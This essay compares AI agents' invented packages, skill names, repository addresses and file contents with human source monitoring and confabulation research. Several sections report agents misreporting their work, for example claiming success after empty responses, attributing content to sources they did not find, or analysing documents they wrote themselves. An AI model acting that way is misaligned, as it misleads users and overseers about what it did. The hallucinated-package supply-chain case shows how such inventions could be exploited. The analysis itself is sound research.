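# Why AI agents invent files, tools and results: what human source monitoring research suggests

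## What do AI agents invent, and why look to human memory for an explanation?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by running commands, reading files and searching the web, with a language model choosing each step. They sometimes report or rely on things that do not exist, such as a software package, a web address, the contents of a file they never opened, or the result of a test they never ran. Psychologists have studied a similar failure in people for over forty years. People mistake something they imagined or inferred for something they saw, and some patients with brain damage give detailed accounts of events that never took place. How much this research can explain about AI agents is an open question.

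The package react-codeshift is a well-documented case. JavaScript programmers share code through a public registry called npm, and the command npx fetches a package from it and runs it. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, reports finding instructions to run react-codeshift in 237 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, although nobody had ever published a package of that name. Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026, before anyone else could.

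The name react-codeshift blends two real packages, jscodeshift (a tool for rewriting code automatically) and react-codemod (a set of rewrites for the React framework). Eriksen traced it to a single change in one repository, dated 17 October 2025, which added 47 "skills" that a language model had written. A skill is a text file that tells an agent how to do a particular job. At least two of the 47 contained commands to run react-codeshift, with plausible file paths, and apparently no human had reviewed them. Other programmers then copied the files. About a hundred repositories kept them in the original location, one user put them into more than thirty projects, and somebody translated them into Japanese.

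After the registration, Eriksen tracked the downloads. An unused name normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, all from automated mirrors and security scanners, and then none. This one got about 74 on the first day and then one to four a day, which Eriksen attributed to agents following the skill files. That is a reasonable interpretation, though a download count can't show whether an agent or a person ran the command. The package was empty, so it harmed nobody. If an attacker had registered the name first, the same commands would have downloaded the attacker's code.

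A model made up the name react-codeshift months before the agents tried to install it. The agents invented nothing themselves, because they got the name from an instruction in a file. To explain what went wrong in a case like this, we need to know where an agent's text comes from.

### Models, agents and context windows

A language model is a program that continues text. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) describe how it works in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. During training, the program learns from an enormous body of text to rank which token (a word or piece of a word) most probably follows a given sequence. To answer a question, it selects a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. It often picks at random among the most likely tokens, so the same question can get different answers. After the initial training, developers use human feedback to adjust the model and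 make its answers more useful and accurate.

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which reflect patterns in the training text. The model cannot look up documents in these weights, so it can generate a real package name and an invented one by the same process and with the same fluency.

Besides its weights, a model has a context window, which is the text it can read at a given moment, including its instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier output. An agent can also make tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, read a file or query a service. The model writes the request, and ordinary software carries it out and places the result in the context window. The model then continues, often for hundreds of steps.

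Tool calls bring in facts from outside, but nothing forces the agent's final report to agree with them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user has to trust that the agent queried the mail service, that the service returned three messages, and that "about the deadline" describes those messages and is not a guess. The report can be right about some of these and wrong about others.

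Agents invent many kinds of things, so "resource" here means anything an agent can cite, open, call or hand over, such as a file, a package, a reference or a test result.

### Where a statement can come from

A statement in an agent's report can come from the model's weights, from text the agent received, or from text the model wrote earlier. Most statements combine these sources, but some recorded failures can be traced fairly clearly to one.

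*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a working session with Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The model drew up accurate tables from a project's result files but wrongly described what one of the project's scripts did. It presented the measured numbers and the made-up description in the same tone. The description presumably came from what the weights make likely for a script of that name in that kind of project. The author noticed inconsistencies, challenged them, and checked the source documents instead of relying on the model's assurances. The model then conceded that it had made up the description, which it called statements "I invented to sound complete". That explanation deserves some caution, because it is also model output, produced under challenge.

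*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's invented content came mostly from text it had received. A user asked the agent to find a certain report and turn it into a training manual, and the request described the report's three theoretical pillars. Several searches found nothing. The agent then said it had found "alternative sources" and wrote the whole manual. The researchers used a method that estimates which part of the context drove an output, and the main source it identified was the user's request. The core of the manual therefore came from the request, but the agent attributed it to other sources.

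The third origin, the model's own writing, is the easiest to lose track of. In the most severe cases in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents that could not obtain a document wrote one, saved it under the requested filename, and read and analysed it as though they had downloaded it. Markers in a context window usually separate the user's messages, the tool results and the model's own output. But when an agent reopens a file it wrote, the text is marked as a tool result, just as a genuine download would be, so the marker doesn't show who wrote it. Something similar happened on a larger scale when the name react-codeshift passed from one model's output into other agents' instructions.

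### Three terms from psychology

Source monitoring means judging where a piece of remembered information came from. For example, someone who remembers that a shop closes at six may have to work out whether they heard it from a friend or read it on a sign on the door. According to the dominant theory, summarised in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people do this by weighing qualities of the memory, such as its perceptual detail, its setting in time and place, and any trace of the thinking that produced it.

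Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined, inferred or produced. For example, someone on a train might wonder whether they locked the front door or only meant to. An externalising error is judging that something you produced yourself came from outside. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) say reality monitoring is worth studying in machines because a system that cannot tell its own output from a user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts the user supplied.

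Confabulation means producing false memories or claims without intending to deceive. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that clinicians see it most in conditions with severe memory impairment, such as dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. Patients typically believe what they are saying, and their stories tend to fit the rest of their lives.

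### Hallucination or confabulation?

Most people call a model's inventions hallucinations. Computer scientists took the word from psychology, where it means a perception that feels real but has no external cause. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) argues that the word fits because the invented text similarly appears to be based on a real source, and a reader cannot easily tell at first glance that it is not.

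The main complaint about "hallucination" is that a language model perceives nothing, and so cannot misperceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, proposed "confabulation" instead. They see a model's errors, like a patient's, as mistaken reconstructions that draw on existing knowledge, expectation and context. They also compared language models to the brain's left hemisphere working without the restraint of the right, but this comparison is hard to use because it doesn't predict when a particular model will err. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the word is more considerate towards people with mental illness and does not suggest malice. De Boer and colleagues, who work in psychiatry, accept "confabulation" for text but think "hallucination" fits speech recognition better, because those programs turn sound into words and sometimes insert words that nobody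 spoke.

Others find "confabulation" little better. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of the definitions in use, notes that this word is also linked to mental illness. In an exchange of letters reported in *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, a writer named Brender agreed to drop "hallucination" but objected that defining confabulation by the absence of an intent to deceive suggests that the model could have had intentions. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* makes the same objection and extends it to "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. Wyatt (2026), however, argues in *Output first* that "bullshit" is the right word for some model outputs, though not all.

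Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words, with the most careful argument. They say a metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can match their parts, or because the thing it borrows from is itself unclear. They find "confabulation" unclear because specialists apply it to memory disorders, to certain delusions and to healthy people explaining their own choices. Even if the word is limited to seeming to remember an event from one's own past that never happened, they argue that it doesn't fit a chatbot, which has no personal past to misremember.

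This last objection has less force against an agent than against the chatbots of 2024, because an agent's session has a history. A log usually shows, for example, whether the agent opened a file at the twelfth step. The agent's statements about its own earlier steps can therefore be true or false, and someone else can check them, even though a log is not an experience.

The charge of obscurity, however, also holds within computer science, where "confabulation" has conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim,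 Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for confident errors that persist however one rephrases the question or changes the model's settings. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion" instead, because the model gives the right answer on some attempts.

Kim and colleagues also cite a survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication". That is probably the safest word for what agents do, provided it means only presenting something as real or observed when it does not exist or the agent did not observe it. This definition leaves intent open, although some readers take the word to imply dishonesty. Whether a model in some sense has the information that a resource is missing is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

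### When is a parallel more than a resemblance?

It is easy to find resemblances between human and machine errors. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) matched model errors to six phenomena from psychology. One was source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where it came from. They asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then to cite a source for its description. The model cited a paper that does not exist and summarised it.

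This error resembles source amnesia, but other explanations fit equally well. The description may have come from thousands of training texts, in which case there was no single source to forget. Or, after a request for a citation, text that looks like one may have been the most likely continuation. Calling the error source amnesia does not help to choose between these explanations or predict when the error will happen again.

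A stricter test starts from the predictors of human error, the conditions under which people confabulate or misjudge a source more often. A human predictor has a measurable analogue in agents if it meets three conditions:

- researchers can vary it in agents, as psychologists vary it or compare it in people;
- fabrication then rises or falls in the same direction as the human error;
- the effect remains once they have ruled out rival explanations.

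Leading questions show how this would work. De Boer and colleagues cite the finding that witnesses who hear that two cars "smashed" into each other may later remember broken glass. A similar experiment could give an agent a folder that contains no settings file. Half the time the user would ask whether there is such a file, and half the time what time limit the file sets. If the agent invented a time limit more often when the question assumed the file existed, the first two conditions would hold. But developers also train models to be obliging, so the agent might only be going along with the user. Another version could put the same assumption in a document that the agent reads and have the user make a neutral request. If the agent still invented a time limit, obligingness towards the user would be a weaker explanation.

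Response bias, a tendency to give one answer regardless of the facts, is another explanation to rule out. A model that attributes every word to the user will score perfectly on words the user supplied, without showing any ability to tell sources apart. To guard against this, Ranjan and colleagues have models copy the second word of some pairs and make up the second word of others, then ask whether each word was copied or made up. They also vary how much conversation comes between the word and the question, much as psychologists vary the delay between learning and test.

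When a model's weights are available, researchers can record and alter the numerical activity behind each word. If they found a signal that separates received text from text the model wrote, and weakening that signal made the model fabricate more, this would be far better evidence of a source-monitoring failure than any pattern in the model's answers. The test does not require this evidence, however. De Boer and colleagues hold that people and models behave alike but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. They may be right, but an engineer could still use a predictor from human memory to judge when an agent is likely to invent a file.

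## How often do current agents invent resources, and what do the inventions look like?

Agents invent four main kinds of thing: names, the contents of something missing, abilities and actions. An agent may recommend a skill that nobody has published, describe a chart that the user forgot to attach, offer to email a report when it has no email tool, or say that it updated a file it never touched. These kinds can overlap, as when an agent summarises a file it never opened and so invents both the act of reading it and its contents.

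In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) sorted agents' errors in a similar way. They built working copies of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and set nine models 224 tasks in them, such as finding a misfiled document and deleting it. Another model then read the logs of 3,955 runs and labelled the errors. The labels for inventions covered invented outcomes, states, actions, context and capabilities. Invented parameters, the values an agent fills in when it calls a service, were put in a separate category with other parameter mistakes.

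The labelling model, Gemini 3 Flash, found at least one invention in 36.8% of the runs, with rates from 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. These percentages are a rough guide, because Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the nine models under test. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect some files in a "hub", a new feature of Box. It tried an older feature, got empty responses and reported success anyway.

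### Invented skill names

The largest study of invented names, *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), measured how often an agent asked to recommend a skill names one that exists. Skills are the instruction files through which the name react-codeshift spread. Anthropic published a standard format for them in December 2025, and one registry, SkillsMP, now lists more than 1.7 million. That is too many to browse, so programmers often ask an agent which skill to install.

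The researchers used 15,000 prompts. For 10,000 of these, they took the description of a popular published skill and asked for the skill's name, so a correct answer always existed. The other 5,000 were questions that people had posted on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News, and for many of those no suitable skill exists. The researchers tested four models on their own and eight agents. The prompts included an instruction to leave the answer blank if the system could not verify a name. A name counted as invented only if it appeared in no registry and in no skill file on GitHub.

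All 12 systems invented names. The average rate was 36.0% for the models on their own and 36.9% for the agents. Rates ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0% for the OpenCode agent running Ministral-3 8B, a small open model. The average was 29.4% on the prompts that had a correct answer and 43.1% on real developers' questions.

These rates are shares of the distinct names a system produced, not of its answers. If a system recommended one real skill a hundred times and two invented skills once each, its rate would be 67%, even though almost all of its answers named a real skill.

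A system can also leave most prompts unanswered and still be unreliable when it answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave no name for 90.9% of the prompts, but 81 of the 234 names it gave were invented. GPT-5.4-mini left 52.5% of the prompts unanswered. Nine other systems left even more unanswered and had much higher rates, so this can't be the main reason for GPT-5.4-mini's low rate, although Yuan and colleagues say it is. GPT-5.4-mini also produced more real names than any other system. When the same model ran inside two agent programs with a different search tool, its rate rose to 23.3% in one and 25.5% in the other, so the software around a model seems to affect the rate considerably.

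The paper reports 5,669 distinct invented names in total, 92.8% of which each came from only one system. These figures do not fit the counts for the individual systems, which add up to more than 18,000. Even if all 12 systems had produced every shared name, the sum would be only about 10,000. The paper calls the 5,669 names "confirmed", so they may have passed a stricter check. In that case, some of the rates above are too high.

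### What the invented skill names look like

Many invented names describe a job, such as file-system-operations or text-editor-tool. Others are the names of real products, such as visual-studio-code. When a correct answer existed, the models often paraphrased it. For a skill called monitoring-cpu-usage, one model answered cpu-performance-monitor on some attempts and cpu-performance-analyzer on others.

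The invented names are rarely misspellings of real ones. A typical invented name differs from the nearest real skill name by six single-character changes. Of the 5,669 invented names, 851 (15.0%) exactly match a real package on npm or on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. In those cases, the models had apparently learned the name of a package and then gave it as the name of a skill.

Some systems also repeat the same invention when given the same prompt again. Yuan and colleagues gave seven systems the same 500 prompts ten times each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, its most common invention for that prompt appeared in 7.8 of the ten runs on average. For one prompt, it answered citation-compass in all ten runs, when the real skill was citation-chasing-mapping. The small open models varied much more, and their most common invention appeared in only 1.5 to 2 of the ten runs.

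Different models sometimes invent the same skill name. Six of them invented classification-model-builder, and 410 invented names came from two or more models. This is a small share of the total, but the overlap is hard to explain unless the models have learned similar patterns for what a skill for a given job would be called.

Changing the settings did not help much. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, mostly changed which wrong name appeared. Larger models did better in some families. Ministral-3's rate was 51% for the version with 8 billion weights and 30% for the one with 14 billion, though the larger version still turned k8s-deploy into kubernetes-progressive-delivery.

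### Invented repository addresses

Research on software repositories shows more clearly when models invent names. A GitHub address contains a project's name and its owner's name. People usually remember only the project, so when they ask an agent to clone it (download a copy), the model has to supply the owner. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the command to clone each of 15 projects, 100 times per project.

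The models gave a wrong address 0.9% of the time for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects from 2025. In 53 of the 60 pairings of the six models with the ten recent projects, the model never gave the right owner. Spira and colleagues think the difference comes from the training data, because the models got a project right only if it predated their training cutoff.

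The wrong addresses follow a few patterns. All six models sometimes used the project's name as the owner's name, and this was the most common error in 15 of the 60 pairings. Depending on the model, 34% to 64% of the addresses named a real GitHub user who had nothing to do with the project. Some answers contained only a placeholder such as "username".

The paper's summary gives rates of "up to 85%" for repositories and "up to 100%" for skills. These are maximums rather than typical rates, and results depend heavily on the model and on the name the user asks for. The repository figure is also lower than the worst results above, in which a model got a project's address wrong every time.

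### Does web search help?

Spira and colleagues also tested three models inside Cursor CLI, a coding agent that can search the web. When the agent searched before cloning a repository, 6.6% of the addresses were wrong, compared with 99.1% when it didn't search. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs.

Whether the agent searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. When the user asked it to "clone" a project called librepods, the agent searched in 95% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash and in none with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the user asked it to "print a shell command to clone" the same project, it searched in 10% of runs with Gemini and 80% with Sonnet. Both requests need the same fact, so these differences probably don't reflect sensible judgement about when to look something up.

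Search reduced invention much less for skills than for repositories. Even with a search tool and instructions to use it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 49.4% of the distinct skill names it gave. Yuan and colleagues point out that a search for file-system-operations returns plenty of pages about file systems, but these don't show that anyone has published a skill with that name. A search for a repository usually leads to a page with the exact address. The models may also have ignored the instruction to search on some prompts, as they often skipped searching in Cursor CLI.

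### Four defences against invented skill names

Yuan and colleagues tested four ways to reduce invented skill names. They tried the first three on four open models, using 2,000 of the prompts.

The most effective method was retrieval grounding. Software found the ten real skills whose descriptions were closest to the user's request and added them to the prompt. The model then had to choose from those ten or give no answer. The average rate of invention fell from 40.8% to 3.2%.

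However, even with retrieval, the models rarely found the right skill. The best of them named it for 16.0% of the prompts that had one. Retrieval helped the two weakest models, raising Ministral-3 from 1.7% to 12.9% and Granite 3.3 from 2.2% to 15.4%. It hurt the two stronger ones, with Qwen 3.5 falling from 16.5% to 10.0% and Nemotron-Cascade-2 from 20.7% to 16.0%.

In Yuan and colleagues' own figures, the share of prompts without an answer fell slightly with retrieval, from 73.9% to 68.0%. This doesn't support their conclusion that retrieval makes agents safer mainly because they answer less. A better reading is that the models replaced invented names with real ones, often the wrong ones. The lookup may be partly responsible, since a model cannot choose the right skill if it is not among the ten retrieved.

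In the second defence, the model reviewed its own answer and removed any name it could not verify. This cut the average rate of invention only to 33.2%, while the share of prompts without an answer rose to 87.4%. With Ministral-3, the rate went up. The third defence added this review to retrieval, which lowered the rate from 3.2% to 2.7% but left more prompts unanswered.

A separate test helps explain why self-review did so little. The researchers gave seven models a mixture of real and invented skill names and asked whether each skill existed. When the names came from their own earlier answers, the models said no about 91% of the time, rejecting most of the invented names but also 90% of the real ones. This is response bias, and a model that said no to every name would have done about as well at telling the two apart.

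The fourth defence was to accept a name only if at least two systems produced it. This removed 92.8% of the invented names, but also more than half of the real ones. Requiring three systems to agree removed over 98% of the invented names but kept only 21.9% of the real ones.

### Inventing the contents of something missing

Researchers can test whether a model will invent contents by removing something it needs and checking whether it answers anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that used questions about scientific charts with all the charts removed. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave a deceptive response, usually an answer about a chart it had not been given, in 87% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 9%.

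OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this kind of situation. It gave the model partly or wholly impossible tasks, including some where the image had been removed from a question or a tool returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The low score therefore shows that the training worked in similar situations, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would behave when something else is missing.

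The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the next two models and splits the chart questions into those with strict rules for the answer, such as "Only output an integer", and those with looser rules. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones. All figures are for the models' "thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer.

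| Share of deceptive responses | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart removed, strict answer rules | – | – | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Chart removed, looser answer rules | – | – | 34.1% | 54% |
| Chart removed, no split reported | 87% | 9% | – | – |
| Browsing tool returns errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding task is impossible | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 put following the instructions ahead of declining to answer. A model told to output only an integer can't say that the chart is missing without breaking that instruction. This explains part of the increase, but GPT-5.2 still invented an answer in 54% of cases under the looser rules, compared with 34.1% for GPT-5.1. The strict rules also made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, so they do not force a model to invent an answer.

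Some of the rise from 17.6% to 25.6% in the coding figures may not be fabrication. In some tasks, the instructions did not match the code GPT-5.2 was given, and the model tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, because the model was trying to do what the user asked and did not falsely claim success.

### Invented abilities and actions

User complaints give a different picture from laboratory tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The study used a language model to pick out posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user did not expect. It found 6,623 of these failures and sorted them into 23 categories.

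Four of the categories concern false accounts that an agent gives to its user, and together they make up 17.3% of the failures:

- 679 reports concerned the agent's own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them.
- 213 concerned the files and systems the agent was working with, such as whether something existed.
- 204 concerned the agent's tools and abilities.
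- 52 concerned the sources it cited.

Not all of these are inventions. Mittal and colleagues' example for tools is an agent that said it could not send email when it was connected to Gmail, so it denied an ability it had. The category for sources also includes real sources that say something different from what the agent claimed.

The counts also don't show how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users written examples of the failures and asked which ones they had encountered. The ranking of the categories in this survey had almost no relation to their ranking on Reddit. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and they can only post about what they notice. The survey participants judged false reports about actions to be both serious and hard to notice, so Reddit users may well have missed many of them.

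### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

These studies counted different things, so the closeness of two of the rates (36.9% and 36.8%) doesn't show that agents invent skills about as often as they invent anything in office work. Yuan and colleagues divided the number of invented names by the number of distinct names. Pysklo and colleagues counted whole runs, and a run with many steps gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Spira and colleagues counted single requests.

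The choice of questions matters at least as much. Spira and colleagues could have reported a rate near zero or near 100%, depending on whether they asked about old or new projects. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, counting false claims about tools, made-up facts and citations, and several other faults. The same model invented answers to more than half of the questions whose chart was missing. Both figures can be right, because users seldom ask about missing charts.

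Even for one model in one study, the rate can vary across sets of prompts. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenCode running Nemotron-Cascade-2 invented 27.5% of its names on the full set of prompts and 22.8% on the 2,000 prompts they used to test the defences. They report a rate of 11% for the model on another subset of 4,000 prompts.

Companies also change their tests. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations people had had with GPT-5.2, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label deceptive replies. This is closer to ordinary use than a set of questions with the charts removed, but its results cannot be added to the rows in the table above, because the test is different.

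### Which inventions have become rarer?

Comparisons are most reliable between models given the same test. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, so later models may do better or worse.

OpenAI's models have become much less likely to invent information after a tool fails. The rate fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5 and stayed near 9% for the next two models. The rate at which models answered questions about missing charts fell even more steeply at first, then rose again. A newer and more capable model is therefore not always less likely to invent something, and how often it does so can depend on how its developer balances honesty against following instructions.

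Newer models know more names, but they still invent some because people keep publishing new projects and skills after a model's training ends. Claude Opus 4.7 had training data from after the release of the skills format, yet without web search 36.7% of the distinct names it gave were invented. Looking things up can compensate for missing knowledge, at least for repositories. When asked directly for repository addresses, Claude Opus 4.5 got 72.3% of them wrong for recent projects. Inside Cursor CLI, where it searched the web in 73% of runs, it gave no wrong addresses for the same projects.

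Results on the office tasks also suggest that agents invent more when they lack information. When Pysklo and colleagues gave the models the manual for the service they were using, the share of runs with an invention fell by 21.2 percentage points. The manual helped most with hubs, a feature that Box opened to outside software only in July 2025, after most of the models had finished training. Scores on hub tasks rose by 19.0 points on average, compared with 3.4 points on other Box tasks. The two best models gained about 31 points on hub tasks and nothing on the others, presumably because they already knew the older features.

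## How do people tell what they perceived from what they imagined or inferred?

People constantly add to what they see and hear. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and John Bransford tested people's memory for short stories. In one story, a spy threw a secret document into the fireplace. Listeners often claimed later to have heard that the spy burned it, though the story hadn't mentioned burning and the spy might have been hiding it in an unlit fireplace. In *Reality Monitoring*, a magazine column written decades later, Johnson describes the question this raised: if people build so much of what they remember, what stops them from making up everything?

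Johnson and Carol Raye published an answer, their theory of reality monitoring, in 1981. In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the idea to other questions about where a memory came from, such as which of two friends told a story. Their source monitoring framework is still the usual starting point for research on the subject.

### Memories carry no label of origin

According to the source monitoring framework, a memory usually has no label showing where it came from, unlike a computer file, which can record who created it and when. Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring* that an event leaves many features in memory, such as objects, colours, places, emotions and the thoughts a person had at the time. The person later recalls some of these features and infers from them where the memory came from.

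Memories of things people perceived tend to contain more perceptual detail and a clearer setting in time and place than memories of things they imagined. Imagined things tend to leave more traces of mental effort, such as the work of forming a picture. Someone who remembers a car's colour and the corner where it stood will probably conclude that they saw it. If they instead remember working out that there must have been a car, they will probably conclude that they inferred it.

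These are only tendencies. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so anyone who judges by vividness will sometimes be wrong. People can also supply convincing detail for something that never existed. Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, mention a description of a nonexistent tape recorder as "small, black, in a case, with no visible antenna". False memories contain less perceptual detail than true ones on average, but that doesn't show whether a particular memory is true.

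### Do people really use these features?

The framework predicts that people will confuse two sources more often when the memories they leave are more alike. Garrison, Bond and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring what is real* (2017) with familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". They gave 45 participants 192 pairs, some on a screen and some through headphones. Some pairs were complete, while others were missing the second word, which participants had to supply. Participants then either said the pair aloud or thought it silently. After every 24 pairs, they took a test in which they were given the first word of a pair and had to say whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or not met the pair before.

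People recognised the pairs they had completed themselves better than the pairs they had received whole (89.8% against 82.8%, corrected for false recognition). But when they recognised a pair, they did not always know where its second word came from. When they had supplied the word themselves, they judged its source less accurately if they had been listening than if they had been reading. The framework predicts this, because a word in one's head is more like a spoken word than a printed one.

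Mental effort also seems to leave a trace that helps people judge where a memory came from. People who mentally complete half of a shape later have trouble remembering whether they saw the half or the whole, mainly when the shape was easy to complete. In Garrison and colleagues' experiment, people judged sources better after saying the pairs aloud than after thinking them. The researchers suggest that planning to say a word they have just thought of takes people more effort than planning to repeat a word, and so leaves a more distinctive trace. They did not test this explanation directly.

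Externalising errors also made up a larger share of the mistakes than the reverse error, taking a perceived word for an imagined one. This held whether people had read or listened, and whether they had spoken or thought. Garrison and colleagues give two possible reasons from earlier research. People may accept a small amount of perceptual detail as proof that something came from outside. Or they may believe they would remember having thought of a word, so when they find no such memory they conclude it must have come from someone else. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect.

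People can be better at one source judgement than another about the same event. Garrison, Moseley and colleagues (2017), in *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, found that 47 people were better at remembering whether they or the experimenter had read a word pair aloud than at remembering whether they had seen the second word or supplied it.

### Quick judgements and slow ones

Most source judgements are fast. A memory comes to mind with plenty of detail, and the person accepts without deliberation that it happened. Johnson and Mitchell call this heuristic judgement. The slower kind, systematic judgement, involves looking for further evidence and reasoning about it. For example, someone may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then reject the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that week.

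How much people check a memory depends on their goals and how serious a mistake would be. Someone telling an anecdote at dinner may accept the first version that comes to mind, but would probably look for reasons to doubt it when giving evidence in court. People can therefore apply different standards of evidence to the same memory. What they want to be true and what those around them believe can also affect the standard they apply.

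Several conditions make source errors more common. Being distracted during an event, or attending closely to one's own feelings, can leave the details of the event poorly connected in memory. Similar sources are harder to tell apart. People are less likely to check a memory's source carefully if they are distracted or short of time while remembering. Damage to the frontal lobes can disrupt source monitoring so badly that a patient confabulates.

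In this theory, the same processes produce both right and wrong judgements. An error requires only misleading features or a standard of evidence that is too lax for the case.

### Remembering books that were not there

A schema is stored general knowledge of what usually goes together, such as the desk, chair and books in an office. In 1981, William Brewer and James Treyens had people wait briefly in a graduate student's office and then tested their memory of the room. The office contained no books, but 30% of people recalled seeing some. While 90% recalled the typewriter, which people expected to find in an office at the time, only 50% recalled a skull that was also there.

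The 90% may overstate how much people remembered, because some may have only assumed that an office would have a typewriter. Brewer and Treyens said they could not distinguish these people from those who remembered it, so a correct report doesn't prove that the person observed what they reported.

Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, object that the office study misrepresents memory because the experimenters had removed something nearly every office has. They ran a similar study with photographs of ordinary kitchens, offices, dining rooms, hotel rooms and streets, and removed nothing. One group listed the objects they would expect in each kind of place. Another looked at photographs for two or ten seconds and later recalled what was in them.

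When people recalled an object that they would expect in such a place, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 18% for unexpected objects. Steyvers and Hemmer also scored the first group's lists as if they were memories of the photographs. This group had seen no photograph and relied on expectation alone, but the first object on the list was right in 85% of cases.

These results are consistent with the office study because the two error rates measure different things. The 9% is the chance that an expected object is absent when somebody reports it. The office study's 30% is how often people report an expected object that is absent. Steyvers and Hemmer have only one figure comparable to the 30%, which is that 19% of people recalled a tablecloth in a dining room that had none. That rate is lower, but it comes from one object in one photograph.

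People who fill in details from a schema are therefore usually right, and make mistakes mainly when something they expect is missing. GPT-5.2's results on missing charts differ from its results in everyday use for a similar reason.

Some of these errors may arise in perception rather than memory. Steyvers and Hemmer also showed people the photograph of Brewer and Treyens's office and asked them to name what they could see. Three people named a book while looking at the photograph, apparently because some other objects looked like books. Some of the people who "remembered" books may have made the same mistake while in the room.

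### Word lists and false recognition

Expectation can also produce a false memory of a single word. In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott method, people study a list of words such as "thread", "haystack" and "sharp", which all relate to "needle", a word that is not on the list. Many later say that "needle" was there. The source monitoring explanation is that they thought of "needle" while studying the list and later mistook the thought for a word they had read.

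In *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*, Devitt and Foster (2025) showed people eight lists of twelve words, with each word on screen for two seconds. After a one-minute task with other material, people saw words one at a time and judged whether each was old (studied) or new. Adults aged 18 to 35 called 82% of the studied words old. They also called 67% of the theme words missing from the lists old, compared with 19% of unrelated new words. Adults over 65 called a similar share of the missing theme words old (71%), but only 8% of the unrelated new words.

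In a test of misleading information in the same study, people attributed false details from a text to a film. They watched a silent film of an electrician stealing from a client's house, then read an account of it that contained some false details, such as Pepsi where the film had shown Coke. When they later had to choose between the true and false details, the younger adults chose the false one 58% of the time if the account had suggested it and 32% if it had not.

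### Joining parts of two real memories

People sometimes combine parts of two things they have encountered into something new to them. After meeting a Mr Gillcrest and a Mr Rosemond, a person might greet "Mr Rosecrest". *Memory-conjunction errors* (Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran, 1992) gave this kind of mistake its name. The package name react-codeshift has the same form.

In one experiment, 48 students spent about 20 minutes memorising 24 made-up two-syllable words. After a 15-minute computer task, they saw 18 words and circled those they thought they had studied. Six were studied words, six joined syllables from two different studied words, and six joined a studied syllable to a new one. The students circled 93% of the studied words and 33% of those that joined two studied syllables. They were about three times as likely to circle a word that joined two studied syllables as one with only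 one studied syllable. Having two familiar syllables therefore made a new word seem much more familiar than having one.

The same thing happened when people had to recall the material. Another 24 students studied 18 sentences such as "The lawyer saw the bear" and wrote down as many as they could remember. Thirteen of them wrote at least one sentence that combined nouns from two different sentences. Only three sentences in the whole experiment combined a studied noun with one that had not appeared.

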